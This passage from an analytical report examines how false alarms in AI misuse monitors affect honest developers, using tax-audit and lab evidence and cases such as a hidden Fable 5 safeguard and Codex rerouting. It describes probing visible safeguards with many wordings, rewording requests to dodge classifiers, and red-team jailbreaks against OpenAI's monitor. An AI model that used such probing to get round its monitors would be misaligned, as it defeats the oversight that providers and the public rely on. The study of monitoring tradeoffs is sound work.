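| Indonesia | Giving paid work to relatives | The certainty of an audit | Public embarrassment and, rarely, prosecution |
| China, phone factory | Using better methods when no manager was near | A manager's approach across the open floor | Complaints and blame |
| Gujarat, after the reform | Little that was cheap | The dates of audits, but not of repeat readings | The auditor's pay and the plant's penalties |

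We can't tell from the conditions how much people will avoid a monitor, or whether the monitoring is worthwhile. All three were present in Indonesia, and the audits still reduced missing spending by about 30%. The conditions are also a pattern across five very different studies, none of which varied them one at a time.

Many developers have a cheap alternative to a monitored AI service. The engineer who wouldn't send Anthropic his passport finished his security fix with open-weight models on rented servers. A developer who needs the strongest model available may have no good substitute, so her position is more like that of a plant in Gujarat. But if developers leave, the provider learns less than Ecuador's tax authority did. Firms there still had to file returns, so the authority could see their reported costs jump.

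The timing of AI monitoring is less predictable than that of American air monitoring. Providers run classifiers on requests as they arrive, so developers have no equivalent of the five unmonitored days, and Zou found no pollution gap around stations that measured daily. But developers can predict which content will be blocked. Anthropic publishes the categories it blocks, and a programmer who has been blocked a few times may guess that the word "exploit" was the trigger and leave it out.

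But predictable audits can also deter theft. Indonesian officials stole less because they knew auditors were coming. People can exploit a predictable monitor only if they also know what it will miss.

AI services clearly meet the last condition. A developer gets her answer if she doesn't set off an alarm, so she gains from making her request look harmless, whether or not it is. The stakes may not need to be high, since workers at the phone factory put on a show for managers mainly to avoid arguments and blame. Developers might likewise start disguising their requests out of annoyance, long before they fear losing their accounts.

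### Honest people and mistaken monitors

None of these studies measures the effect of a false alarm. Research on honest taxpayers after an audit comes closer. Ecuador's notices were probably right in most cases, because other companies' records usually miss some of a firm's revenue. The Indonesian officials who lost money because of the audits had been planning to steal it. People like these avoid a monitor because they expect it to flag them correctly. An attacker who moves to an open-weight model does so for the same reason, but an honest developer has much less reason to hide from a monitor she expects to be right.

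The workers Bernstein studied are the closest match to honest developers. They broke a rule while doing useful work and expected blame from people who would notice only the broken rule. A penetration tester is in a similar position if the provider blocks her whole line of work. Like the workers, she may find it easier to hide what she is doing than to explain it, especially if her explanation goes to a classifier that can't check it.

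But the curtain changed how much managers could see, not how often they misjudged what they saw. The students saw a few warnings and no harsher discipline. The experiment is therefore evidence about being watched, which is a rival to false alarms as an explanation for secrecy among developers. The two explanations are hard to separate here, since the workers disliked being watched partly because they expected managers to misunderstand them. If the managers had understood and approved of the tricks, the curtain might have made much less difference.

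The factory also took less risk by not watching its workers than an AI provider would take by not monitoring developers. A faster way to apply stickers is unlikely to hurt anyone, and managers could tell from the count of defect-free cards whether a line was doing well. A provider that stopped reading a security engineer's requests would have no such count, and might not learn that its model had helped a criminal until after a break-in. The workers also had to stay on the line, where the factory could keep measuring their output, while a developer can switch to another model.

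## Does a wrong accusation do more harm than being watched?

A mistaken accusation can do harm that accurate monitoring doesn't, but people seem to react mainly to how often mistakes happen and how much they lose as a result. In laboratory games, accurate fines made players far more cooperative, and mistaken fines undid part of the gain. Evidence from real tax audits is more mixed, with some taxpayers reporting less income after an audit cleared them, but the largest study finding no change.

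### Audits that found nothing

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives tax returns a risk score, and a high score makes an audit more likely. If the auditor finds nothing to correct, the high score was a false alarm, much like one from a misuse monitor.

Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2019), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Tax Noncompliance?*, compared 2,453 self-employed Americans whose 2007 returns the IRS had audited with similar people drawn from 6,922 it hadn't. Those who had to pay more tax after the audit reported about 64% more income than similar unaudited people the next year, and 44% more after three years. Those whom the auditors cleared reported about 15% less than similar unaudited people the next year and 21% less after three, though by the usual margin of error the first-year shortfall could be from 1% to 30%.

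Gemmell and Ratto (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Taxpayer Audits*, had already found the same pattern in Britain, where the tax authority, HMRC, audits some people at random. People became less compliant after HMRC cleared them and more compliant after it caught them. According to a summary of a talk by Gemmell, some taxpayers responded most clearly once they knew the audit's result.

Resentment is only one possible reason for the fall. Some of the Americans whom the auditors cleared had presumably cheated, and may have learned how little an audit can detect. Others may have discovered that they had been paying too much, or assumed that the IRS wouldn't audit them again soon. Researchers call this last possibility the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place.

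Most of the American audits were still open when the taxpayers filed their next return, so what they learned from the result probably doesn't explain the first-year fall. A loss of trust fits the timing better, because honest taxpayers know the suspicion is wrong before the audit ends.

The fall may also not be real. Suppose two plumbers each report $40,000. One earned exactly that, and the other earned $60,000 but hid a third of it, just this once. Next year both earn the same amounts and report everything, so the second plumber's reported income rises to $60,000. An auditor would have cleared only the first plumber, but a comparison group of unaudited people who reported $40,000 will include some like the second. The group's average rises, so the first plumber's income seems to have fallen relative to the group's, although it hasn't changed. Beer and colleagues chose a separate comparison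 group for the people the auditors cleared and checked that the two groups' incomes had moved together before the audit. That helps rule out lasting differences between the groups, but it can't identify which unaudited people an auditor would have cleared.

Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) dealt with this problem more directly in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*. They used data on more than 53,000 people HMRC had picked for random audits, and compared people it had cleared with people it would clear in a later year. An audit that found no errors had no effect on whether someone reported more tax than before. People who turned out to have underpaid became 18 percentage points more likely to report more tax. HMRC doesn't tell people that an audit is random, so an honest taxpayer could reasonably have thought she was under suspicion.

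This is the strongest evidence against a general effect, but Advani and colleagues recorded only whether each person's tax had gone up, not by how much. If a woman's tax bill would have dropped from £5,000 to £4,500 anyway and she reported £4,000 out of spite, their measure would miss the extra £500 drop.

Norway's tax authority randomly checked people's claims for miscellaneous deductions on their tax returns. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) found that the 1,238 people whose claims the authority corrected claimed 12% less the next year. The 2,238 people it cleared showed no significant change. When the researchers matched people more closely with unaudited taxpayers, every estimate for the cleared group pointed towards larger claims, but only the sixth-year estimate came close to statistical significance. Some of the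 cleared taxpayers never knew their return had been checked, so they can't have felt accused.

Besnek and Partington (2023), in *Changes to Voluntary Compliance Following Random Audits on Income Tax Returns*, found that self-employed Australians who were cleared in a random audit then reported about A$1,898 less tax a year, a fall of roughly 14%. Small companies that passed their audit reported A$4,848 more, and people without a business showed no clear change. The study used Gemmell and Ratto's method, which compares cleared taxpayers with a mixture of honest and dishonest ones, so these differences may partly reflect who was in each group rather than the effect of the audits.

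The American and Australian falls were both among the self-employed, who have more control than employees over how much they reveal. The British sample combined the self-employed with landlords, pensioners and company directors, which could have hidden a fall among them. If the effect is real, it should worry AI providers, because developers also have a lot of control over what they reveal. But Australia's small companies presumably had a lot of control too, and they reported more.

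The way an authority checks people may matter as well. The IRS now does about 85% of its audits of individuals by post. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that self-employed people reported 3% less tax in the first year and 6% less in the second when a postal audit began before they had filed their next return. Face-to-face audits that began equally early raised reported tax by an average of 42% over the two years. A form letter is closer to a monitor's notice than an interview is, and in an earlier survey most people the IRS had audited by post said they hadn't been audited. But postal audits that began later raised reported tax by 26%, so being impersonal can't be the whole explanation. These figures also combine people the IRS cleared with people who owed more.

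### Fining people who had cooperated

In a laboratory, researchers can choose at random whom to punish by mistake, which removes the problem of the two plumbers. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, had 390 economics students in Copenhagen play a game in groups of five. Each student received 20 points and could keep them or put them into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave every member 0.3 points, so the group received 1.5 points in total but the giver got back only 0.3.

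The researchers then fined students 60% or 80% of whatever they kept. At first the fines were always accurate, but later they were wrong with a probability of 25% or 50%. In one version, a student might have to pay the full fine even if she had put everything in the pot. In the other, a student who had kept everything might escape the fine.

Let *s* be the fine on each point a student keeps and *p* the chance of a mistake. Compared with keeping a point, putting it in the pot gains her, on average,

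$$0.3 + (1-p)s - 1.$$

The formula is the same for both kinds of mistake, in line with Png's point about wrongful convictions and acquittals.

| Chance of a mistake | Gain per point with a 60% fine | Gain per point with an 80% fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| 25% | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.40 | −0.30 |

Being watched and accurately punished made students in this game much more cooperative. Accurate fines of 80% raised their average contribution from 24% of their points to 86%. Mistakes lowered contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the size of the fine and the chance of a mistake. Some of that fall may have come from the order of the rounds, because the accurate round always came first and people usually become less generous as such games go on.

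Wrongful fines and missed ones did about equal harm, except in the version with the larger fine and a 50% chance of a mistake, where students gave 1.7 points less with wrongful fines than with missed ones. Students did see wrongful fines as more unfair. Asked how the average participant would judge each mistake, 58% chose "unfair" or "very unfair" for a wrongful fine, compared with 45% for a missed one. They were also willing to give up points to have missed fines instead of wrongful ones, but no more than the change would save them on average.

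The students made these choices knowing they might be wrongly fined, but before learning whether they had been. The experiment therefore mainly measures the effect of fearing a wrongful fine. In the last part of the game, after they had found out, those who had been wrongly fined contributed slightly more than the others, but the difference could easily be chance. The experiment gives no sign that being wrongly fined made people less cooperative.

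In Rizzolli and Stanca's *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), participants played a game in which they could steal from one another. Failing to punish thieves and punishing innocent people both weakened deterrence, but punishing innocent people weakened it more. Markussen and colleagues describe the difference as slight and attribute it to risk aversion, because honesty becomes risky when the authorities sometimes punish honest people. Rizzolli and Stanca found that the expected gains from stealing explained the whole difference, with no significant role for other psychological factors.

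Both experiments support counting a false alarm as a loss to the developer, as the break-even formula does. On this evidence, frequent mistakes give a developer less reason to cooperate even if she isn't angry about them, while a single mistake may make her furious without changing what she does. But a laboratory fine of a few points, which a computer imposes at random, is a poor test of anger, because nobody had questioned the students' honesty or put their jobs at risk. The players also couldn't hide what they did or leave for another game, which are the responses that matter most for AI monitoring.

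### Essays that software flagged

Students whose teachers use software to detect AI-written text are in a position more like a developer's. A program assesses their honest work by its appearance, and they may not be able to find out why it was flagged.

Turnitin, which sells one of these detectors, made the opposite choice from Anthropic, which chose a wide safety margin. Turnitin told Times Higher Education (*‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*) that it tests to keep false positives under 1% and accepts missing some AI-written text in return. Even at 1%, the detector would falsely flag about a third of honest students at least once over 40 essays, if the errors are independent.

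How much harm a flag does depends on the school. In NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025), an official of the Broward school district says the district uses Turnitin's tool for conversation and feedback, not grading. Turnitin says its results shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student. But in the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, Keith Altman says some schools penalise students on a detector's output alone. Altman is a lawyer whose firm represents accused students, so he would naturally see the worst cases.

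A wrongly accused developer might react like the student in *AI detection pushed my students to use AI*, an essay by a teacher. The accusation was unfounded, but the student's paper still went ungraded. To guard against another accusation, the student took out several AI subscriptions and studied how detection works. The student also decided not to tell other professors what had happened, saying "I don’t believe they will view me favorably." The false accusation clearly made the student more secretive about having been accused, but there is no sign that the student hid any work. A developer might similarly avoid telling a client or a new provider that her account had once been suspended by mistake.

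According to *Students Are Using AI to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, a blog post that offers no data, other students spend significant time rewriting honest work just to lower a detector's score. This is plausible because clear, consistent writing may look more machine-generated than uneven writing. Such rewriting is the closest parallel to a programmer removing the word "exploit" from a legitimate request.

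Fear of a false flag seems common even among students who haven't been accused. Barlow, in *Falsely Accused of AI Cheating?*, cites a 2026 survey by Studiosity and YouGov in which 75% of students who use AI reported at least some stress about detectors wrongly flagging them for cheating. The figure covers only students who use AI, and it measures their feelings rather than their behavior.

False alarms can also lead people to keep more records, as the earlier calculation about a developer's own log predicted. Altman says some schools require students to submit drafts or version histories to avoid failing. Barlow's guide advises accused students to gather evidence, including a Writing Report from GPTZero. GPTZero published the guide and also sells detection software, so it can profit from both the accusation and the defence.

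None of this shows how many students began keeping drafts because of a false flag. The best-documented records are ones that schools demand, and a student who hands over her drafts to avoid failing hasn't become more open by choice. Still, those schools meet the main condition in the calculation, that someone will read the record. If a teacher looks only at the score, a student gains little by saving drafts and more by changing her sentences.

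She may well do both. A version history would then show her replacing good sentences with clumsier ones, which a suspicious reader might take as evidence of cheating. A log that shows a developer rewording a blocked request until it got through could be misread in the same way.

### How much of this applies to a blocked prompt?

A blocked prompt usually does far less harm than a tax audit or a charge of cheating. The developer loses a few minutes or gets an answer from a weaker model, and nobody asks her to prove her innocence. If audits that clear people have at most a modest effect on what they report later, a single block should have hardly any effect on what a developer discloses.

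But blocks can be much more frequent than tax audits. The IRS audits only about 1% of self-employed people a year, while a developer may run several sessions a day. The laboratory games suggest that frequency matters a lot. With the 80% fine, contributing to the pot is profitable if the chance of a mistake is below 12.5%, and the measured harm was greater at a 50% chance than at 25%. The 12.5% threshold depends on the numbers the researchers chose, so it isn't a safe limit for AI monitors. The pattern fits what developers have reported, though. Most users of Fable 5 rarely ran into a block, and the loudest complaints came from biologists and security specialists, who ran into them constantly.

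An audit also ends with a verdict, so both the taxpayers in these studies and the tax authority eventually learned that nothing more was owed. A developer who falls back to a weaker model normally gets no verdict, and her next identical request may fail in the same way. The tax studies could therefore understate the effect of a false alarm that nobody corrects. The case of the accused student whose paper went ungraded is closer to the developer's situation, but we can't tell from one student how common the reaction is.

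Taxpayers and students also can't leave as easily as developers can. A study that measured openness only among developers who stayed with a provider could find no effect of false alarms, yet miss those who had left.

The evidence best supports a limited effect. Occasional blocks that cause little disruption should leave most developers about as open as before. Frequent blocks give them a reason to reword their requests or leave, whether or not they feel insulted. The student cases provide too little evidence to confirm the earlier prediction that a serious accusation with a proper hearing leads to better records, but one of them shows that an unresolved accusation can lead to secrecy.

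## Which monitoring designs keep honest developers in view?

A provider that wants to keep honest developers in view can block them less often or make each block less disruptive. It can also hide the block, so that the developer has no reason to react. Anthropic tried hiding blocks with Claude Fable 5 and gave it up within two days.

### Hiding the intervention

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against frontier LLM development, such as building the systems that train large language models. Anthropic worried about helping other companies build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's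 internal activity.

The passage was deep in a 319-page document, but critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the "under the table" restriction appalling, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Much of the anger was about the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but "intellectually consistent", and said the hidden restriction did the damage. Other critics disliked the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wished Anthropic had dropped the whole category.

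On June 11 Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8. In its statement, which frb1 reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that this would mean more false positives. It had hidden the earlier safeguard so that it could be targeted more narrowly, since people can probe a visible one to find out what it misses.

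Suppose a rival company tries 100 wordings of a request for help with a training system. If a notice appears within ten seconds whenever the safeguard triggers, the company can test all 100 in about 17 minutes and keep the ones that get through. If Fable instead gives a plausible but weakened answer, the company may have to build and run something to find out how good it is. At a day per test, 100 wordings would take more than three months. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a provider can draw a hidden boundary closer to the requests it wants to stop than a visible one, which needs a wider safety margin and so causes more false alarms.

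Honest developers can't easily detect a hidden block either. They may spend the same day testing bad advice as the rival, and they can't report a false alarm they don't know about. Anthropic said its hidden safeguard had "very few false positives", but users had no way to check. After the safeguard was made visible, a commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* was switched to Opus while trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false alarm, and Opus's answers were good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message announcing it.

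Hiding a block keeps a developer in view only until she finds out that hidden blocks exist. After that, she may suspect one whenever she gets a poor answer. Her suspicion raises *p*, her estimate of the false-block rate in the break-even formula, even if no hidden safeguard ever affected her.

### How much of Fable's traffic was affected?

Reports of the dispute gave very different figures because Anthropic had published estimates for different safeguards. The original system card estimated that a hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, so all the visible safeguards together affected fewer than 5%. The hidden safeguard didn't cause a fallback, so the sessions it weakened were presumably counted in the 95%.

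The 0.03% is an average, so the share could have been much higher for some organisations. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build large models are likely to send more traffic than average.

Both figures include requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so neither is a false-positive rate. The 0.03% also describes a safeguard that no longer exists. Anthropic's revised system card says the visible version shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development, but gives no number. It also says Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and left precision for later.

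### Codex users on an older model

OpenAI had already had a similar problem with Codex, its coding tool. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, disclosed that the company would route some high-risk traffic to less capable models. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that while the company calibrated its monitors, they might affect legitimate developers. OpenAI had therefore told users in general terms that they might be rerouted, but it didn't yet tell them when this happened.

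In *Ask HN* (2026), a paying user reports that Codex became much slower and began to feel different on the afternoon of February 12. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The same thing happened again after the user had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log shows which model answered but not why, so a fault could also explain the switch.

A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* appears to quote the company as saying that it planned to notify users about rerouting and that they could regain access by verifying. By August, OpenAI said that users might see a message about a fallback model, among others.

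The Codex user could at least find the switch in a log. Fable's hidden safeguard would have been harder to catch because it weakened Fable's own answers, so a log would still have named Fable as the model. Being able to see a switch also matters to anyone testing a model. In reply to Anthropic's June statement, one developer said that testers could now separate their results by the model that produced them.

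### Proving who you are

A verification programme lets a provider block a penetration tester less often without loosening the safeguards for everyone else. In return, the tester has to reveal more about herself and her work.

Anthropic and OpenAI divide their cybersecurity programmes into tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December 2026 and OpenAI's November description of its programme, Daybreak.

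| Tier | Who can apply | Main requirements | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, account security, description of the work | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Stronger security, background checks, evidence of professional testing | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authority to test such systems, and a review involving the US government | None |
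| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | None given |

Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work.

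The security engineer who wants to prove that her company's login server has a flaw might not know which tier to choose. OpenAI puts proof-of-concept exploits in Red, so her company would have to apply for that tier. At Anthropic, her request might count as checking a vulnerability, which Defense Access allows, or as writing an exploit, which it doesn't.

Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data, but customers with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep the exemption for internal work. This is more generous than in July, when Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention, in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, to set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Customer-held logs should eventually give members another option. OpenAI handles retention separately, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero retention.

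Some honest developers can't meet the programmes' terms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets a freelance penetration tester apply to its red-team tier as an individual. If she registers a one-person firm, she can't supply two certified testers, so at Anthropic she would need an accreditation or a vulnerability credit in the firm's name. She would need a second approval from Anthropic to work for clients, and OpenAI doesn't let members use Daybreak for customer-facing services. The cybersecurity programmes don't help biologists, although Anthropic's system card describes a separate trusted-access programme for them.

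An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other reasons for exclusion. Anthropic may turn down an applicant if it can't confirm the applicant's identity, or if it thinks local law could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These exclusions may be sensible, but the people they affect still have security work to do, and some will do it with a model that requires no verification.

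Other developers could join but won't. Techtipsy, the engineer who refused to send his passport, could have used a driving licence and might now wait only two days, but he objected to handing over any identity document. He was also making a one-line fix, and few people will go through an identity check for that. Someone who uses a pseudonym has a stronger reason to refuse, as does a consultant whose client forbids data retention. A company dealing with a break-in may accept every condition except the wait.

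It also matters what applicants get in return. Daybreak Blue gives individuals fewer refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 and seems more worth applying for. Members of either programme can still have legitimate work blocked.

Neither company publishes block rates for the same users before and after verification, so it is hard to say how well these programmes work. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are slow because of high demand, which suggests that many firms find the terms acceptable, but this is not evidence about developers who never applied. Verification can also weaken security, because an attacker who passes the check faces fewer blocks. OpenAI lists this among its remaining risks.

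### A cheap check, then a careful one

A provider can also make fewer mistakes about people it has no information on. One way is the design OpenAI uses for Astra, in which a slower, more careful check runs only on content that a fast check has forwarded.

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the first check sends 5% of the earlier example's 100,000 legitimate sessions and 95% of its 100 harmful ones to the second check. The second check then flags 2% of the legitimate sessions it receives and 95% of the harmful ones.

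| | Legitimate sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100,000 | 100 |
| Sent to the second check | 5,000 | 95 |
| Flagged by the second check | 100 | about 90 |

Of the 190 sessions flagged, 90 are harmful, a precision of 47%. The single monitor in the original example caught the same number of harmful sessions with a precision of 8%. The provider runs the expensive check on only about 5% of its traffic.

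The error rate may be higher than 2%, because the first check has already removed the easy cases. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of what remains, it raises 500 false alarms and precision falls to 15%. The two checks together also miss more misuse than either does alone, because the second examines only what the first flags.

GPT-5.3-Codex has a two-part monitor of this kind, and its system card reports error rates for both parts. The first part decides whether content concerns cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content. A reasoning model then decides whether the content is harmful or high-risk. OpenAI tested this second part on deliberately difficult examples that experts had labelled.

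| What the second check read | Share of prohibited content it caught | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four alarms on the model's answers were wrong. The test concentrated on borderline cases and on jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so this isn't the rate ordinary users experienced. The share of false alarms in real traffic could be higher or lower, because misuse is rarer there but harmless requests are usually easier to recognise. OpenAI says it accepted a high share of false alarms to catch more of the dangerous requests.

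The monitor still missed a lot. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the second check and found six jailbreaks that worked on all of the sample requests they had been given. They also found 132 cases that the check should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests when given up to 200 tries. A monitor can evidently annoy many honest users without stopping a determined attacker. OpenAI adds that false positives can delay the discovery of real attackers by increasing reviewers' workload.

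The probe that Alfano and colleagues tested shows that a check can use less compute without being less accurate. But they compared the probe with a text monitor instead of running one after the other, so their results don't give the error rate of a combined monitor.

### Responding in steps

A provider's response to an alarm can matter as much as the alarm's accuracy. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched, logged-in users got its advanced cybersecurity abilities by default. OpenAI asked them to verify their identity only if they used the high-risk abilities frequently. It kept a running record of each account's risk and could respond with a warning, restriction, suspension or ban.

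This order suits someone who needs help with one exploit a year, because she never has to decide whether a ten-minute job is worth a passport check. The people asked for proof are also those who gain most by providing it. But an attacker may get several answers before their record is bad enough for OpenAI to act, and may then return under another name. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks won't always detect a banned user who comes back.

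To respond in steps, a provider needs a record of what an account has done. OpenAI describes blocking individual API requests only for customers with zero data retention. A provider that can review a developer's past requests can wait before acting, so a developer who lets it keep her logs may have fewer requests blocked. Joshua Saxe's proposal of broad access with close monitoring relies on the same exchange of visibility for fewer blocks.

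A fallback is also a mild step, but its value depends on which other models developers can use. Because of its safeguards, Fable 5 performs only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. A security developer whose requests keep triggering the fallback therefore loses little by switching to an open-weight model of similar strength, such as GLM-5.2.

### Appeals and human review

Few developers will appeal a $40 block, so appeals are most useful when a mistake has lasting effects. Claude users can report a mistaken fallback with a thumbs-down or a short command, and API customers can fill in a form. Anthropic says it uses these reports to improve its classifiers, which may help later developers, but the person who reports the mistake still doesn't have the answer she asked for.

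A mistaken suspension or a rejected application is worth disputing. In July, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and offered them an appeal form. Under its December terms, a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with better evidence. While Anthropic considers a firm for a higher tier, it can grant a lower one that the firm already qualifies for, so the firm can do part of its work.

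OpenAI was much stricter in August. Applicants who failed verification for Daybreak couldn't retry or appeal, and support staff could neither overturn nor explain the result. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited some of them to apply again, without promising to restore their access. Someone who had already handed over her identity documents might reasonably feel that she had received little in return.

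Human reviewers can consider evidence that a classifier doesn't have, such as a contract with a client. But review also means that a stranger may read confidential work. OpenAI reduces this problem by asking people who dispute a block for a short, redacted description of the task, and telling them not to send secrets or the names of targets. These limits make it easier to trust the reviewer with a client's affairs, but they also make a wrong decision more likely.

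A good appeals process could give developers a reason to keep records, in line with the earlier calculation about a developer's own log. But a developer who reads that only about one in ten appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded may decide that her records won't help.

### What the designs have to trade

Each design helps with something and makes something else worse.

| Design | False alarms | Missed misuse | What the provider can see |
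|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weakening | Fewer, but nobody can report them | Attackers find it harder to probe | The same, until users find out |
| Visible fallback | More, because of the wider margin | Attackers can probe it | Less, if blocked users leave |
| Verification | Fewer for members | An attacker may pass the check | More about members |
| Two checks in a row | Fewer than with the first check alone | The misses of both checks add up | The same |
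| Responding in steps | Less harm from each one | Some misuse gets through early | More, because it needs a history |
| Appeals | Some corrected later | An attacker may win one | More about those who appeal |

The evidence for these designs is uneven. OpenAI has tested its pair of checks, though mostly on hard examples. The evidence for visible fallbacks comes from Anthropic's own measurements and the accounts of developers who left. Verification, graduated responses and appeals are in use, but neither company has published a comparison showing that they keep more developers in view.

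Some ideas for AI monitors are still only proposals. The safe-harbour proposal would let researchers register tests in advance, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face wants defenders under attack to get access within minutes. Providers could also borrow from the Gujarat audit reform by having outside reviewers reread a sample of blocked requests and by rewarding the monitoring team for accuracy as well as for catching misuse.

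### When a looser monitor catches more

A stricter monitor can catch less misuse overall if it drives enough traffic away. Here is an invented example. A strict monitor catches 95% of the misuse it sees, but keeps only 80% of risky traffic in view. A looser one catches 90% and keeps 95% in view. If harmful requests leave in the same proportion as the rest of the risky traffic, the share of all misuse that each monitor catches is

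$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 76\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%.$$

The looser monitor catches more if it keeps over 84.4% of risky traffic in view (0.76 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.844). The strict monitor would have to keep 90% in view to match the looser one's 85.5% catch rate. More generally, the looser monitor catches more whenever it keeps at least 1.056 times as much risky traffic in view as the strict one.

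The strict monitor's coverage depends on who leaves. If only honest developers leave, it still catches 95% of misuse, but the provider no longer sees their legitimate security work. If attackers leave faster than honest developers, coverage falls below 76%. A provider can estimate the detection rates with test data, but it can't count traffic it no longer receives.

Coverage also treats every missed request as equally harmful. An attacker who leaves loses access to the provider's model and may have to use a weaker one. Out of 100 attempts at misuse, the two monitors give these results:

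| | Strict monitor | Looser monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 76 | 85.5 |
| Missed on the provider's model | 4 | 9.5 |
| Moved out of the provider's sight | 20 | 5 |

Let *w* be the harm an attacker can do with the alternative model, as a fraction of the harm from a miss on the provider's model. The strict monitor leads to less harm if

$$4 + 20w < 9.5 + 5w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 0.37.$$

If the alternative is nearly as dangerous, driving attackers to it achieves little, and the looser monitor is better. This applies to the exploit code that Amazon researchers got from Fable 5, because every model that Anthropic tested could produce it. But Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, so for the hardest attacks, *w* may be small enough to justify the strict monitor even in cybersecurity.

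The case for strict blocking is strongest where one miss could be catastrophic and no other available model offers the same help. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could materially improve a well-resourced team's chances of developing a new biological weapon. If open-weight models can't do that, *w* is close to zero, and the 5.5 extra misses under the looser monitor matter far more than the 15 extra attempts that the provider can't see under the strict one. A provider might then be right to block honest virologists, even if many of them leave.

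## How could the effect of false alarms be measured?

How strict a monitor should be depends partly on how many honest developers leave because of it. A provider could estimate that number by experimenting on its own accounts, or by comparing accounts just above and just below the monitor's alarm threshold. Complaints and traffic figures are much weaker evidence.

### Complaints and traffic figures

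Complaints are an unreliable measure of how many users leave, because some people who complain stay and others leave silently. In 2023, Reddit changed its terms, and independent apps that many people used to read the site shut down as a result. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reports that about 45% of the users who publicly threatened to leave did so, compared with 22% of all users of such apps. Threats therefore helped predict who would leave, but more than half of the people who made them stayed. The study found no evidence of an overall effect on Reddit, so a provider that watches only its total traffic could lose a fifth of the security engineers who use its service without noticing.

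Complaints also mix several causes, as when techtipsy objected to both the block and the terms of verification. Comparing traffic before and after a change in the monitor has a similar problem, because many other things change at the same time. Fable 5's launch, its new retention rule, its suspension and the release of GLM-5.2 all came close together in June 2026. When Fable returned in July with a stricter classifier, Anthropic also let most subscribers spend only half of their weekly usage limit on it, and after July 7 they needed usage credits. A security engineer who left in July might have done so because of the blocks or the cost.

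Causes are easier to separate when a change affects only some users. The June retention rule didn't affect consumer plans, according to Anthropic, but consumers also got the new monitor. If only business customers pulled back, the retention rule would be the more likely cause. But business customers and consumers differ in many other ways, including how easily they can switch.

The August update to Fable's biology safeguards allows a better comparison because it changed the monitor for only one subject. Suppose biology traffic then rose by 30% and other traffic by 10%. The update might explain the extra 20 points, but they might also come from existing users asking more health questions, since a biologist who left in June may never have heard about the update. By August, Anthropic was also sending blocked biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, which made each block less disruptive.

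All of these comparisons also have to count the people who have left, whom a study of active accounts would miss.

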